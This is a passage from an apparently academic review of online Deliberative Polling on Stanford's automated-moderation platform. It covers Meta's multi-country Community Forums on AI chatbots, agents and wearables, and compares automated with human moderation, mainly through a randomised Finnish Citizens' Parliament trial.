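Another objection would apply even if the rewriting were faultless. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) consider binding votes in which people submit more arguments than anyone can read. They argue that a published rule should choose which arguments each voter sees, using data that anyone can check, so that a voter who suspects bias can redo the calculation. They compare a selection that nobody can reconstruct to a vote count that nobody can audit, which would be unacceptable even if it were accurate. In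 their simulations, the share of available reasons covered by a rule of this kind was within about 0.035 of the highest possible. A random selection covered about as many reasons when every simulated author gave them, but the rule did better when some authors did not.

Their argument is weaker for a Deliberative Poll that only advises and whose experts answer questions in front of everyone. Organisers can still address much of it without giving up much by using participants' own questions, which scored at least as well as GPT-4o's best list in nine of the 12 sessions. They could also publish all the submitted questions and the method of selection, so that anyone who doubted the result could repeat the audit.

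## Running the same deliberation in several countries

Since 2022, organisers have used the Stanford platform to put the same proposals to people in several countries. Meta has sponsored most of these events, which it calls Community Forums, and most have been about AI. Holding the same deliberation in each country makes differences in opinion easier to interpret. In an ordinary poll, Germans and Brazilians may give different answers simply because one group has thought about the subject more. If both have read the same arguments and discussed them under the same rules, any remaining disagreement probably has more to do with their values.

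This only works if the deliberations were alike in the ways that matter, and translation, recruitment and even the calendar get in the way.

### What has to match and what cannot

The proposals, arguments, survey questions and rules of discussion have to match across countries. Suppose the Spanish agenda includes a strong argument against chatbots remembering past conversations and the German agenda leaves it out. If Spaniards then turn against the idea and Germans don't, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the countries or the agendas.

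The rules are the easiest part to copy, because organisers can give every country the same turn length, queue and formula for dividing the time. Gelauff and colleagues expect this to help researchers repeat a deliberation with new participants and isolate the effect of a single change. Researchers also have to check which version of the software ran. In the November 2025 forums, a fault hid the speaking nudges from both Indian and American participants, but Indian participants in the October 2024 forum did see them. The fault therefore matters less for comparing India with the United States than for comparing the Indian results from 2024 and 2025.

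Language, recruitment, session times and equipment have to vary between countries. The AI forum of October 2023 ran over a Saturday and Sunday, which would be a poor choice for Saudi Arabia, where Sunday is a working day. Requiring everyone to bring a good connection and a quiet room would make countries less comparable, because it would exclude more people in Nigeria than in Germany. Gelauff and colleagues suggest stipends for internet access, childcare or renting a space, and Meta says that its forums provide technology, a connection and childcare where people need them.

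The expert sessions differ between countries by design, because the participants choose the questions. A panel in Spain might spend its hour on privacy and a panel in Germany on accuracy, so the two groups would take the second survey having learned different things. Organisers could prevent this only by choosing the questions themselves.

### Translating the agenda

On the Stanford platform, each agenda is in one language. For every language, organisers need a translation of each proposal, argument and recorded introduction, plus up to 20 nudge texts and a list of forbidden words. A deliberation in 19 languages may therefore need as many as 380 nudge texts. The minimum length at which the software submits an unfinished question also depends on the language, and the developers adjusted it for some languages in February 2026.

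A faithful translation can still change how attractive a proposal sounds. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the October 2023 forum on AI chatbots. One proposal was that chatbots intended for amusement should prefer "unpredictable and edgy responses" to inoffensive ones. A translator into German, Spanish or Portuguese has to decide whether "edgy" means daring, provocative or rude, and fewer people will support a rude chatbot than a daring one. Before deliberating, 19 percent of the Germans, 18 percent of the Americans and 6 percent of the Brazilians answered "don't know" to this proposal. The Americans read it in English, so translation was probably not the main reason people found it puzzling.

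Survey researchers often have a second person translate the text back into the original language, which catches mistakes but not always differences in tone. It also helps to compare how much opinions changed in each country instead of the opinions themselves. If a proposal sounds better in Turkish than in English, the wording will raise Turkish participants' answers both before and after the deliberation, and the control group's answers too. Measuring the change therefore removes most of the distortion, but it still affects any claim that Turks support the proposal more than South Africans do.

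### Transcription and toxicity scores in different languages

The speaking queue, the clock and the vote to move on all work the same way in every language, but the tools that rely on the live transcript may not. Speech recognition is generally better in languages where developers have many recordings to train it on.

If the software transcribes a harmless word as an insult, it may start a poll about whether the speaker was abusive. If it misses an insult, participants have to report the speaker themselves. The software may also nudge a participant about an argument the group has just spent five minutes discussing.

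How often this happens in each language is unknown, because Gelauff and colleagues publish no accuracy figures by language for either tool. They list changes that suggest the live transcripts needed improving. Organisers have been able to upload corrected versions since March 2022, and in 2025 the developers moved to a newer speech recognition model and began to transcribe recordings again after events. The developers also replaced the toxicity service in 2026, so toxicity scores from the early forums may not be comparable with later ones in any language.

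The evidence that nudges work is similarly limited, since it comes only from English-language rooms. A nudge that sounds friendly in English could sound like a reprimand in another language. Because the software randomly skips some nudges, researchers could repeat the analysis for each language with enough discussions on the platform.

### Who ends up in the sample

For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov recruited people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang and colleagues give the numbers at each step, which show how much selection takes place before anyone enters a room.

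YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476, about a third, were interested in deliberating. It assigned 3,974 of them to receive an invitation and the other 1,502 to a control group. Both surveys were completed by 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls. Turnout among those invited ranged from 32 percent in Brazil to 44 percent in Spain.

Drawing the controls from the people who wanted to take part strengthens this design, because a control group that included everyone else would have differed from the participants in its interest in the topic. But only 39 percent of those invited ended up in the results, compared with 74 percent of the controls, so the participants were still the more committed group. The German participants and controls disagreed on several proposals before the event. The participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 10 to letting informed users use chatbots however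 they like, including for romance, while the controls gave it 4.8.

YouGov's panels are also made up of people who signed up to answer online surveys. The company weights each sample to match its country's population in age, gender and education, and on that basis Chang and colleagues call the results generalizable to the four populations. Weighting cannot correct for characteristics it does not include. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release, which suggests that people curious about chatbots were more eager to spend a weekend discussing them.

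Differences between the samples make comparisons harder too. The average participant was 39 years old in Brazil and 52 in Germany, so differences between the two countries may partly be due to age. Education is even harder to compare, because the German survey recorded which type of school people had finished but nothing about university.

### Thirty-two countries in December 2022

The largest test of the logistics was the forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, which needed 890 rooms for its 19 languages. Each room used one language, which makes rooms harder to fill in languages with few participants. A language with 400 participants can easily fill its rooms even if some people don't turn up. A language with 40, divided among four time slots, has ten people per slot, and if half are absent, the remaining five may be too few for a room. The software cannot move them to a room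 with space in another language, because they would not understand the discussion.

The need for staff also grows with the number of languages. Supervisors have to understand what people are saying to judge whether someone was abusive, and the helpdesk has to answer people in a language they can read. Automation removes the cost of a moderator in each room but leaves a staffing cost for each language, which is the same for three rooms as for 300.

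Keeping people for the whole event was also difficult. People assigned to rooms spent an average of 2.4 hours in them, about half of the five hours scheduled. This average includes those who left early, many of whom never reached the second survey.

The table therefore gives both the number of people assigned to a room in each forum, from Gelauff and colleagues, and the smaller number who completed both surveys. The 2022 figure of more than 6,300 comes from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, and the others in the last column come from Chang and colleagues and from Meta.

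| Forum | Countries | Assigned to a room | Published sample (completed both surveys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying in virtual reality, December 2022 | 32 countries | 7,863 | More than 6,300 |
| AI chatbots, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,602 | 1,545 |
| AI agents, October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 911 | 887 |
| AI agents, November 2025 | India, United States | 535 | 503 |
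| AI wearables, November 2025 | India, United States | 600 | 550 |

In the four AI forums, between 92 and 97 percent of those who entered a room appear in the results, compared with about 80 percent in 2022.

### A health question in six countries

The format has also been used outside technology companies. In August 2024, the platform hosted a Deliberative Poll on antimicrobial resistance, which develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve so that medicines no longer work on them. The poll ran in six middle-income countries and six languages, and the software assigned 1,495 people to 170 rooms. It was considerably larger than the five-country forum on AI agents two months later.

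Gelauff and colleagues' figures suggest that the deliberation ran at least as smoothly as the AI forums. Rooms held about 12 people on average, which is within the recommended range. Participants spent 2.4 of the scheduled 3.8 hours in the rooms, a larger share than in 2022 or 2023.

Antibiotic resistance also makes the separation of countries more noticeable, because resistant bacteria cross borders. People in one country have a direct interest in how doctors and farmers in another use antibiotics, and might want to hear from them before forming an opinion. Neighbouring countries have less reason to care about each other's rules for chatbots.

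### Opinions on AI chatbots in 2023

The 2023 forum has the most detailed published results. For 36 survey questions, Chang and colleagues subtract the control group's change from the participants' change. The table shows some of the larger differences, in points on a ten-point scale. An asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
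|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90* | 0.00 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can access and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Chatbots should take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
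| Chatbots should present international organisations' views even if local views conflict | −0.55* | −0.09 | +0.49* | −0.25 |
| Users may have a chatbot help with a relationship without the other person knowing | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |

After deliberating, participants in all four countries were less supportive of chatbots using past conversations without telling the user, and more supportive of it if users could see and delete the record. Germany's changes were too small to be significant. This is the forum's best-supported finding, because views shifted in the same direction in four separately recruited samples that deliberated in four languages.

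On other proposals, deliberation moved opinion in different countries further apart. Brazilians turned against giving priority to international organisations' views, while Spaniards became more favourable to it. Brazilians also became more opposed to secret help from a chatbot in relationships, while Germans became less opposed. Averaging the results across the four countries would hide these opposite shifts.

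Most of the measured changes were small. Of the 144 comparisons (36 questions in four countries), 30 were significant: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. The German results need particular caution because in five of the eight cases, the participants had started significantly above or below the controls, and the change brought them closer. These include the largest German shift, towards national organisations as sources. Groups whose first answers are unusual partly by chance tend to give more typical answers the second time, whether or not they deliberate. The Brazilian shift against using conversations secretly is more convincing, since the participants already opposed this more than the controls did and moved further away from them.

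Simple percentages can also mislead when the number of "don't know" answers changes. In Germany, the share who agreed that an entertaining chatbot may say things some people find offensive rose from 37.5 to 44.8 percent because fewer people answered "don't know", while the average rating hardly moved. Deliberation had helped these people form an opinion, but it had not made Germans as a group more tolerant of offensive chatbots.

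### AI agents and wearables in 2024 and 2025

The October 2024 forum was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033 people, larger than the group of participants. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants preferred that users actively choose whether agents remember their preferences, rather than relying on a default setting or a single request for permission. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when the agents were responding to emotional cues. According to the lab, participants also preferred agents adapted to their region or culture over standardised ones.

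The results by country are clearest on the more general question of whether AI has a positive impact on participants' lives. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has compared the answers from three years of forums.

| Year | Country | Positive before | Positive after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
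| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Participants became more positive every time, though by very different amounts. The figures in the table are not adjusted for changes in the control groups. The sponsor or the agenda may have contributed to the rise, but that is a separate question from how the countries compare.

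In 2024, South African participants began as the least positive of the five groups and barely moved, while the other groups gained at least eight points. Comparisons between years are riskier. Nigerians in 2024 and Germans in 2023 discussed different products a year apart, so the 28-point gap between them after deliberation cannot be attributed to nationality alone. Similarly, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI rose in all four countries in 2023 but fell in the 2024 forum, which could be because the countries were different or because people had another year's experience of chatbots.

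Only the United States appears twice. Even before deliberating, Americans in 2025 were almost 12 points less positive than those in 2023. Comparing these two samples removes differences of country and language, though the samples may differ in other ways.

Retaining participants was difficult in India. In *Deliberating AI in India*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the Indian part of the 2024 forum, Serban reports a first survey of 1,068 people. Of the 570 in the participant and control groups, 271 completed the second survey. If those who dropped out differed from those who stayed, weighting by age and education may not have corrected for the difference.

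Meta organised two forums in November 2025, each run in both India and the United States. The first was about how people should use AI agents and where they see most value in them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners and reports a sample of 503.

The second was about AI wearables, such as glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The lab's report on the 319 American participants shows strong support for keeping the wearer in control. The share who wanted glasses to record only on the user's direct instruction rose from 72.5 to 85.5 percent, and opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7 to 80.4 percent, while support for no rules in public places fell from 35.8 to 24.3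 percent.

These are changes among participants only. The Americans and a control group had similar views on nearly every proposal at the start, but the lab does not report how the control group's views changed. News about AI glasses that month could have contributed to any of the shifts. Still, the shifts are larger than most of those in 2023.

### What the sponsors did with the results

The clearest claim of influence is Meta's statement that the 2022 forum "played a direct role" in a product change on Horizon, its virtual reality platform. The company added mute assist, an automatic speech detection tool, to the options for people who build public worlds there. An outsider cannot easily check what Meta would have done without the forum, but the change is specific and addresses the topic people discussed.

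Meta's statements about the AI forums are more general. After the 2023 event, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that teams had been reviewing the findings because they could help with future plans. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* interprets the next results as broad support for personalised AI and an indication of the limits the public wants. In its overview of the programme, as updated in March 2026, Meta names no product change that followed from an AI forum, but says that the forums address long-term questions and may influence several decisions over time.

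The companies have also promised to report back. When the 2024 results came out, the Stanford lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it used them, and that the lab would hold calls to tell participants from every forum since 2022 what had happened. Participants, who had given up a weekend to take part, could then judge whether Meta had taken their views into account.

Meta's summaries need checking against the results by country. Broxmeyer writes that agreement rose through deliberation for letting chatbots use past conversations, as long as people are informed. Agreement rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and only Spain's increase is significant after subtracting the control group's change. She also says that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5 percent on some questions, but the matching figure in Chang and colleagues'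 results is a gain in knowledge. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (produce false information) rose by 20.5 percentage points. The largest increase in support for any proposal was 16 points, in Spain, for making chatbots humanlike.

### Compared across borders, not exchanged

In the 2023 forum, participants from each country discussed the proposals separately in their own language, in what Chang and colleagues call "four independent deliberations". A German worried about data protection never had to answer a Brazilian who found personalisation useful. Describing such events as global or multinational can suggest that people from different countries talked to one another. The combined results also do not represent a world public, because Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many users of its products.

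The five countries in the 2024 forum likewise deliberated independently. Language cannot have been the only reason, because they used only four languages (English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic), so at least two countries could have shared rooms without a translator, presumably Nigeria and South Africa in English. In the 2025 wearables forum, the Americans and Indians also deliberated separately.

The software allows organisers to invite people from several countries to the same group of rooms. Gelauff and colleagues do not say whether this happened in 2022, when many of the 32 countries must have shared a language. Rooms were most likely mixed at two smaller English-language events in May 2023, one on misinformation and the other on algorithms and literacy. The developers list the location of both events as "Worldwide", and assigned 108 and 266 people to rooms.

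Separating participants by country helps with measurement. If Nigerians and South Africans shared rooms, the Nigerian result would depend partly on which South Africans had turned up, and it would no longer estimate what Nigerians would think after considering the issue among themselves. An organiser who wants to know how countries differ should probably keep their participants apart, but one who wants participants to take account of people a policy affects in other countries should mix them.

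Organisers could randomly assign part of each national sample to mixed-country rooms and the rest to single-country rooms, then measure whether hearing from people in other countries changes participants' views. A cheaper option is to hold separate national discussions in the first session and show participants the most popular questions from the other countries in the second.

Live translation would allow mixed rooms in any combination of languages. The platform has offered optional subtitles since 2020, and because only one person normally speaks at a time, software could transcribe each turn, translate it and display it under the speaker's picture. The translated subtitles would be much harder to follow if people talked over one another, as they do in ordinary conversation.

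Machine translation would add another layer of machine-written text that nobody had checked. It would rephrase everything participants say, which Fishkin's moderators are not allowed to do. Transcription errors would carry over into the translation, and speakers of less well-supported languages could seem confused because of software errors. The delay would also make the wait to speak feel longer, and participants with slow subtitles might join the queue later than everyone else. Organisers would have to test whether translated arguments persuade people as well as the originals before treating a mixed-language discussion as fair.

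### Short turns and lists of arguments in other cultures

A critic could object that identical rules for every country only look neutral. Short turns, prompts to quiet participants and lists of pros and cons suit people who learned to state a point quickly and to treat an issue as a debate. Someone who makes a point by telling a story may run out of time before reaching it. A younger participant who waits for her elders to speak first gets a message suggesting she has been quiet too long. A list of pros and cons gives little help to a group that would rather change a proposal than accept or reject it.

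The developers concede part of this when they say that the best group size probably varies with culture, but they do not say the same about the length of turns or the layout of the arguments. If culture affects how many people can talk comfortably together, it probably also affects how long each person needs to speak.

Participants' ratings are some evidence against the objection. In 2023, people in all four countries rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10, and Brazilians were the most positive about the event overall. If the format suited only Americans, their ratings would probably be higher than everyone else's. CDDRL also reports high ratings from the five countries in 2024. However, anyone who found the discussions uncomfortable enough to leave probably did not fill in the last survey, and people in some countries give higher ratings in general.

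Opinion shifts are not conclusive evidence of discussion quality either, because people can change their minds in a poor discussion or keep their views in a good one. In 2023, the United States had the fewest significant changes in opinion and Spain the most, so the format does not seem to move Americans more than others.

The platform's logs would allow a better test because they record who spoke, for how long and how often people joined the queue. Researchers could check whether older people, or men, take a larger share of the speaking time in some countries than in others. Organisers can also change the length of turns, switch off the queue, or replace the pros and cons with a list of considerations that takes no side. If they randomly gave half the rooms in each country 45-second turns and the other half 90-second turns, they could see whether longer turns helped in Turkey but made no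 difference in Germany. The countries would be harder to compare if Turkey had only long turns and Germany only short ones. An experiment in Nepal has already tried the platform with audio only and a different final stage.

Part of the objection applies to Deliberative Polling in general, since human moderators also work from a balanced briefing and try to keep talkative people in check. But a moderator who grew up in the country can recognise a respectful silence and wait, or let an older speaker finish a story, while the software times speech and silence the same way in every country.

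## How automated moderation compares with human moderators

A human moderator who knows when to let a silence last has an advantage over a timer, but human moderators also get tired, and some favour confident speakers without noticing. Several research teams have tried to compare the two overall. The Stanford developers claim that automated moderation does as well as human moderation, though whether this is true depends on what is measured.

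### Five measures of a discussion

Speaking time is the easiest outcome to measure because the platform logs every turn. If women make up half of a group but do only 35 percent of the talking, researchers can check whether the gap is smaller with software than with a human moderator. Equal speaking time does not guarantee equal influence, because a group can let a woman speak and then ignore what she said.

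It is harder to measure whether people give reasons for their views. Research assistants traditionally read transcripts and score each contribution. With the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003, they use criteria including justification, respect and concern for the common good. Steenbergen and colleagues applied the index to parliamentary debates, where speeches are long and formal. A half-finished remark on a video call gives assistants less to assess.

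The other three measures, which are learning, opinion shift and participants' ratings, come from the surveys.

Learning and opinion shift are imperfect tests of a moderator because they also depend on the rest of the event, including the briefing and the experts. Two groups that read the same briefing and question the same experts may learn about the same amount even if one has an excellent moderator and the other a poor one. Participants' ratings depend more on the discussion itself. But each participant usually experiences only one kind of moderation, and someone who has never had a good moderator may be satisfied with just a timer.

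### Scoring contributions with a language model

In their 2024 study of speaking nudges, Gelauff and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate contributions, which is cheaper than paying people to read every transcript. GPT-4 received the topic, the contribution and everything the group had already said about the proposal. It rated four statements about the contribution on a scale of agreement and gave a one-sentence justification for each rating. The table compares its ratings with those of the eight research assistants.

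| The contribution... | Agreement among assistants | Assistants' average rating | GPT-4's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| includes examples or anecdotes | 0.52 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| introduces new ideas, perspectives or solutions | 0.45 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| builds on earlier statements and the proposal | 0.61 | 3.79 | 4.03 |
| raises points likely to improve the discussion | 0.50 | 3.79 | 4.10 |

The researchers calculated agreement like this:

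agreement = 1 − (average variance of the assistants' ratings of a contribution ÷ variance of random ratings)

A value of 1 would mean that the assistants always gave the same rating, and 0 that their ratings varied as much as random ones. Random ratings on a five-point scale have a variance of 2, so an agreement of 0.5 means a variance of 1. The assistants' ratings of the same contribution therefore typically differed from their average by about a point.

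The lack of an agreed right answer limits how well any model can do. GPT-4 did better than one assistant and worse than three, while two assistants together beat it only on examples. When the assistants graded ratings and justifications without knowing who had written them, they gave GPT-4's higher grades than the assistants' own. GPT-4's fluent writing may partly explain this, since fluency can make a doubtful rating look reasonable.

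GPT-4 rated examples and new ideas more strictly than the assistants did, and rated everything else slightly more generously. If it is equally strict everywhere, this bias cancels out when researchers compare two sets of rooms. But it might not cancel out between automated and human-moderated rooms, because the platform limits contributions to 45 seconds. In one American event, they averaged 514 characters, or roughly 90 words. Someone who can talk for two minutes on Zoom has time for a claim and an anecdote in one contribution. A participant on the platform might need two, and the first would get a low rating for examples even though she ended up saying the same things.

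The researchers call their first criterion "justification", but the statement used to score it covers only examples and anecdotes. A participant who argues carefully from a principle could therefore get a low score. All the rooms in the study had automated moderation, so the scores cannot show how rooms with a human moderator would have done. Scoring both kinds of room could help compare them, but researchers would need enough rooms of each, because average quality varied widely even within one event.

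### Comparisons between separate events

In their 2023 evaluation, *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, the developers first argued that the platform performed on par with human moderators. Gelauff and colleagues compared a Japanese Deliberative Poll on the platform with an earlier in-person poll on a very similar topic with human moderators. Participants were about equally satisfied with both. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally online.

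The two events had different participants, dates and settings as well as different moderators. If the online event was the Tokyo poll of April 2020, it took place in the first months of the pandemic, when people had few other chances to meet strangers and may have been unusually glad of one. The result for women is also hard to attribute to the moderator alone. A queue guarantees a hesitant speaker her turn, but she may also find it easier to speak from home.

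A much larger American event, "America in One Room: Climate and Energy", had a control group. In 2021, the research organisation NORC drew two samples from the same panel. The 962 people in one sample deliberated on the platform in 104 small groups, while the 661 in the other only answered the surveys. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) report that the participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change.

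That count compares the participants only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the control group is a stricter test, and 22 of the changes on the 27 questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans pass it. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. A year later, the importance that participants gave to climate change was linked to which party they wanted to control Congress, but there was hardly any such link in the control group.

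This is strong evidence that people change their minds at an event with automated moderation. But no group had a human moderator, so the experiment cannot show whether one would have done better or worse. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues note that an earlier face-to-face event also brought the parties closer together, and that participants rated the platform at least as highly as others had rated projects with human moderators. Both comparisons have the same weakness as the Japanese one.

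The ratings probably also exclude people who left early. Gelauff and colleagues list 1,262 participants in the rooms for this event, 300 more than the published analysis includes. Some of them may be duplicates, though, because a person who switches devices can end up with two usernames.

### A randomised comparison in Finland

The best evidence comes from the Finnish Citizens' Parliament of November 2023, a Deliberative Poll that randomly assigned participants to different kinds of moderation. They discussed four citizens' initiatives, each of which had collected the 50,000 signatures required for the Finnish parliament to consider it. The initiatives called for permitting a trial of supervised rooms where people can use drugs, legalising cannabis, adjusting the fuel tax to keep fuel prices reasonable, and abolishing a vehicle tax on diesel.

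Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, the official report on the event, describe how it worked. The organisers invited 30,000 randomly chosen Finns, of whom 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part, each for one weekend and a payment of €200. The researchers randomly divided them into three arms:

- 237 people on the Stanford platform with automated moderation
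- 234 people on Zoom with human moderators
- 200 people face to face with human moderators, at a hotel in Helsinki

Participants in all three arms received the same briefing, met in groups of about ten and asked experts questions. The same moderators worked on Zoom and at the hotel, so moderator quality was the same in both arms. They were trained and were supposed to step in only if the discussion dried up or if someone dominated, stayed silent or was disrespectful.

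In *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, a presentation given two months after the event, Jäske (2024) reports the average support for each initiative before and after deliberation, on a scale from 0 to 10. The changes in brackets and the last row are calculated from her rounded figures, so they could be off by about 0.1.

| Initiative | Platform, automated | Zoom, human | Face to face, human |
|---|---|---|---|
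| Trial of drug consumption rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 (+0.7) | 5.4 → 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.7 → 6.7 (+1.0) |
| Legalising cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 (+1.3) | 4.0 → 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 → 5.6 (+1.5) |
| Keeping fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 (−0.4) | 7.3 → 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.0 → 5.2 (−1.8) |
| Abolishing the diesel vehicle tax | 6.2 → 5.5 (−0.7) | 6.2 → 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.0 → 4.2 (−1.8) |
| Average size of the change | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

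Opinion moved in the same direction in every arm on every topic. On the drug initiatives, the automated groups moved slightly further than the Zoom groups. But on fuel prices the automated groups hardly moved, while the Zoom groups turned against the initiative by 1.4 points and the face-to-face groups by 1.8. Jäske mentions this exception and adds that opinions seemed to change most face to face, though the statistical analysis was not yet finished.

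A bigger change is not necessarily better, but a Deliberative Poll is supposed to estimate informed opinion, and on fuel prices the estimate differed between the automated and face-to-face groups. A member of parliament who saw only the automated groups' final average of 7.1 would conclude that informed citizens clearly support the initiative, whereas the face-to-face average of 5.2 would suggest that they are almost evenly divided. Part of this gap existed at the start, but most of it developed during the weekend.

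The difficulty of the topic may explain why the results for fuel were different. Jäske observes that people found drug policy easier to discuss than fuel taxation, which was technical. A human moderator may notice that a group is confused and refer it back to the briefing, which the software cannot do. This explanation fits the figures, but chance or some other difference between the arms could also account for them, and two fuel topics are too few to tell.

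*Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, a later conference abstract by Grönlund and Herne, concludes that the degree of change differed slightly but that overall the mode of deliberation did not affect the outcomes. That seems fair for the direction of change, but "slightly" understates the difference in degree for fuel prices.

Participants in every arm learned a good deal, but those in the automated groups learned somewhat less. The automated groups' share of correct answers to factual questions rose from 31 to 51 percent, compared with 32 to 58 percent on Zoom and 30 to 54 percent face to face. The automated groups' gain was about a quarter smaller than the gain on Zoom.

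#### What the participants thought of it

More than 90 percent of participants were satisfied with the event. Satisfaction was highest in the face-to-face groups and lowest in the groups with the automated moderator. Jäske also reports statistically significant differences in how people experienced the discussion. Those in the automated groups were the least likely to feel that they had played an important part, that others had listened to them and that they could say what they thought. They also gave the lowest ratings for how well others had justified their opinions.

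The most surprising result is that the Finnish participants rated the automated moderator the least even-handed of the three, although its developers had chosen a plain speaking queue so that everyone could see that the procedure was fair. The participants may have had a different idea of fairness from the developers. The queue treats every request to speak alike, even the sixth from a talkative man. A human moderator can interrupt him to invite someone else to speak, and the group may think this fairer even though it treats the two people differently. Jäske notes that the human moderators had plenty of this work to do.

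These results do not fit well with the organisers' first public statements. In Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, an earlier article for Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund that helped pay for the event, Grönlund said that the setting did not seem to have much effect on opinions or on participants' experience. Herne added that automated moderation was considerably cheaper and so a viable way to involve citizens. Her conclusion may still be right, because a government might accept slightly less satisfied participants if it can afford ten times as many, though it should be aware of the trade-off.

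#### What differed besides the moderator

Comparing the two human-moderated arms shows the effect of meeting online, because the moderators were the same. Comparing the platform with Zoom comes closest to showing the effect of the moderator, but the two groups also used different software. Many people already knew Zoom, and few can have known the Stanford platform. If its video froze more often or its buttons confused people, they might have felt less heard for reasons unrelated to the moderator. The queue and the short turns, though, are part of how the platform moderates, so their effects belong in the comparison.

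A fourth arm could test whether the software's rules or the screen made the automated groups feel less heard. A human moderator would run the discussion on the same screen, with the platform's queue and agenda management switched off. If those groups felt as well heard as the Zoom groups, the software's rules would explain the difference. If they felt as poorly heard as the automated groups, the screen would be the more likely cause.

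If the face-to-face arm was smaller because people dropped out on learning they would have to travel, those who remained may have been more committed than the people online, which could explain part of their larger change in opinion. Any such dropout would affect the comparison between the two online arms much less.

The participants' ages may limit how far the result applies elsewhere. Thirty-nine percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 24 percent of the Finnish population, and people over 65 were under-represented. Younger people are probably more comfortable with unfamiliar software, so an older sample might show a larger gap. Older participants also changed their minds more on at least one topic. Across all three arms, support for drug consumption rooms rose by 1.8 points among the oldest group and 0.4 among the youngest.

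In their 2026 chapter, Gelauff and colleagues describe the comparison as still under peer review, with only a technical report available. They write that it found similar opinion shifts in all three arms, but they do not mention the lower ratings. Fishkin and Siu, two Stanford researchers who work on the platform, were on the project team, although Finnish professors led it and a Finnish university's foundation was the main funder.

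### Nepal and Britain

In a second randomised trial, held in Nepal in May 2025, 268 people discussed agricultural policy on the platform in a single 90-minute session. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there despite greater technical difficulties. They cite a paper on the trial by Reul and colleagues (2026), which is also still under review and which Gelauff co-authored.

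The Nepalese participants could hear but not see each other. Audio needs much less bandwidth than video, so a platform that works without video could reach people with slower connections. But the trial compared the platform with offline deliberation, so the groups differed in both setting and moderation. If the online groups did worse on some measure, the cause could be that participants couldn't see each other, that they had no human moderator, or both.

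A fault also hid the speaking nudges during the trial, so Reul and colleagues tested the platform without them. If the results still held up, nudges may have little effect on opinion shift, which would fit with how few extra contributions they produce. The trial cannot show whether working nudges would have made people feel more included.

The third trial, from Britain, compares online and in-person workshops, so it provides no evidence on how automated moderators compare with human ones. Between July and November 2025, the research foundation Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services, half of them online and half in Newcastle, Birmingham and London. It randomly assigned 280 people to the workshops. All the workshops followed the same 3.5-hour plan, used Nesta's own digital platform and had human facilitators from the same team.

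Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports no significant difference between deliberating in person and online in discussion quality, how effective participants thought the process was, or how far their attitudes shifted. Participants enjoyed the in-person workshops a little more, rating them 9.26 out of 10 compared with 8.75 online. Nesta offers to design such events for clients, so it has some interest in showing that its online platform works.

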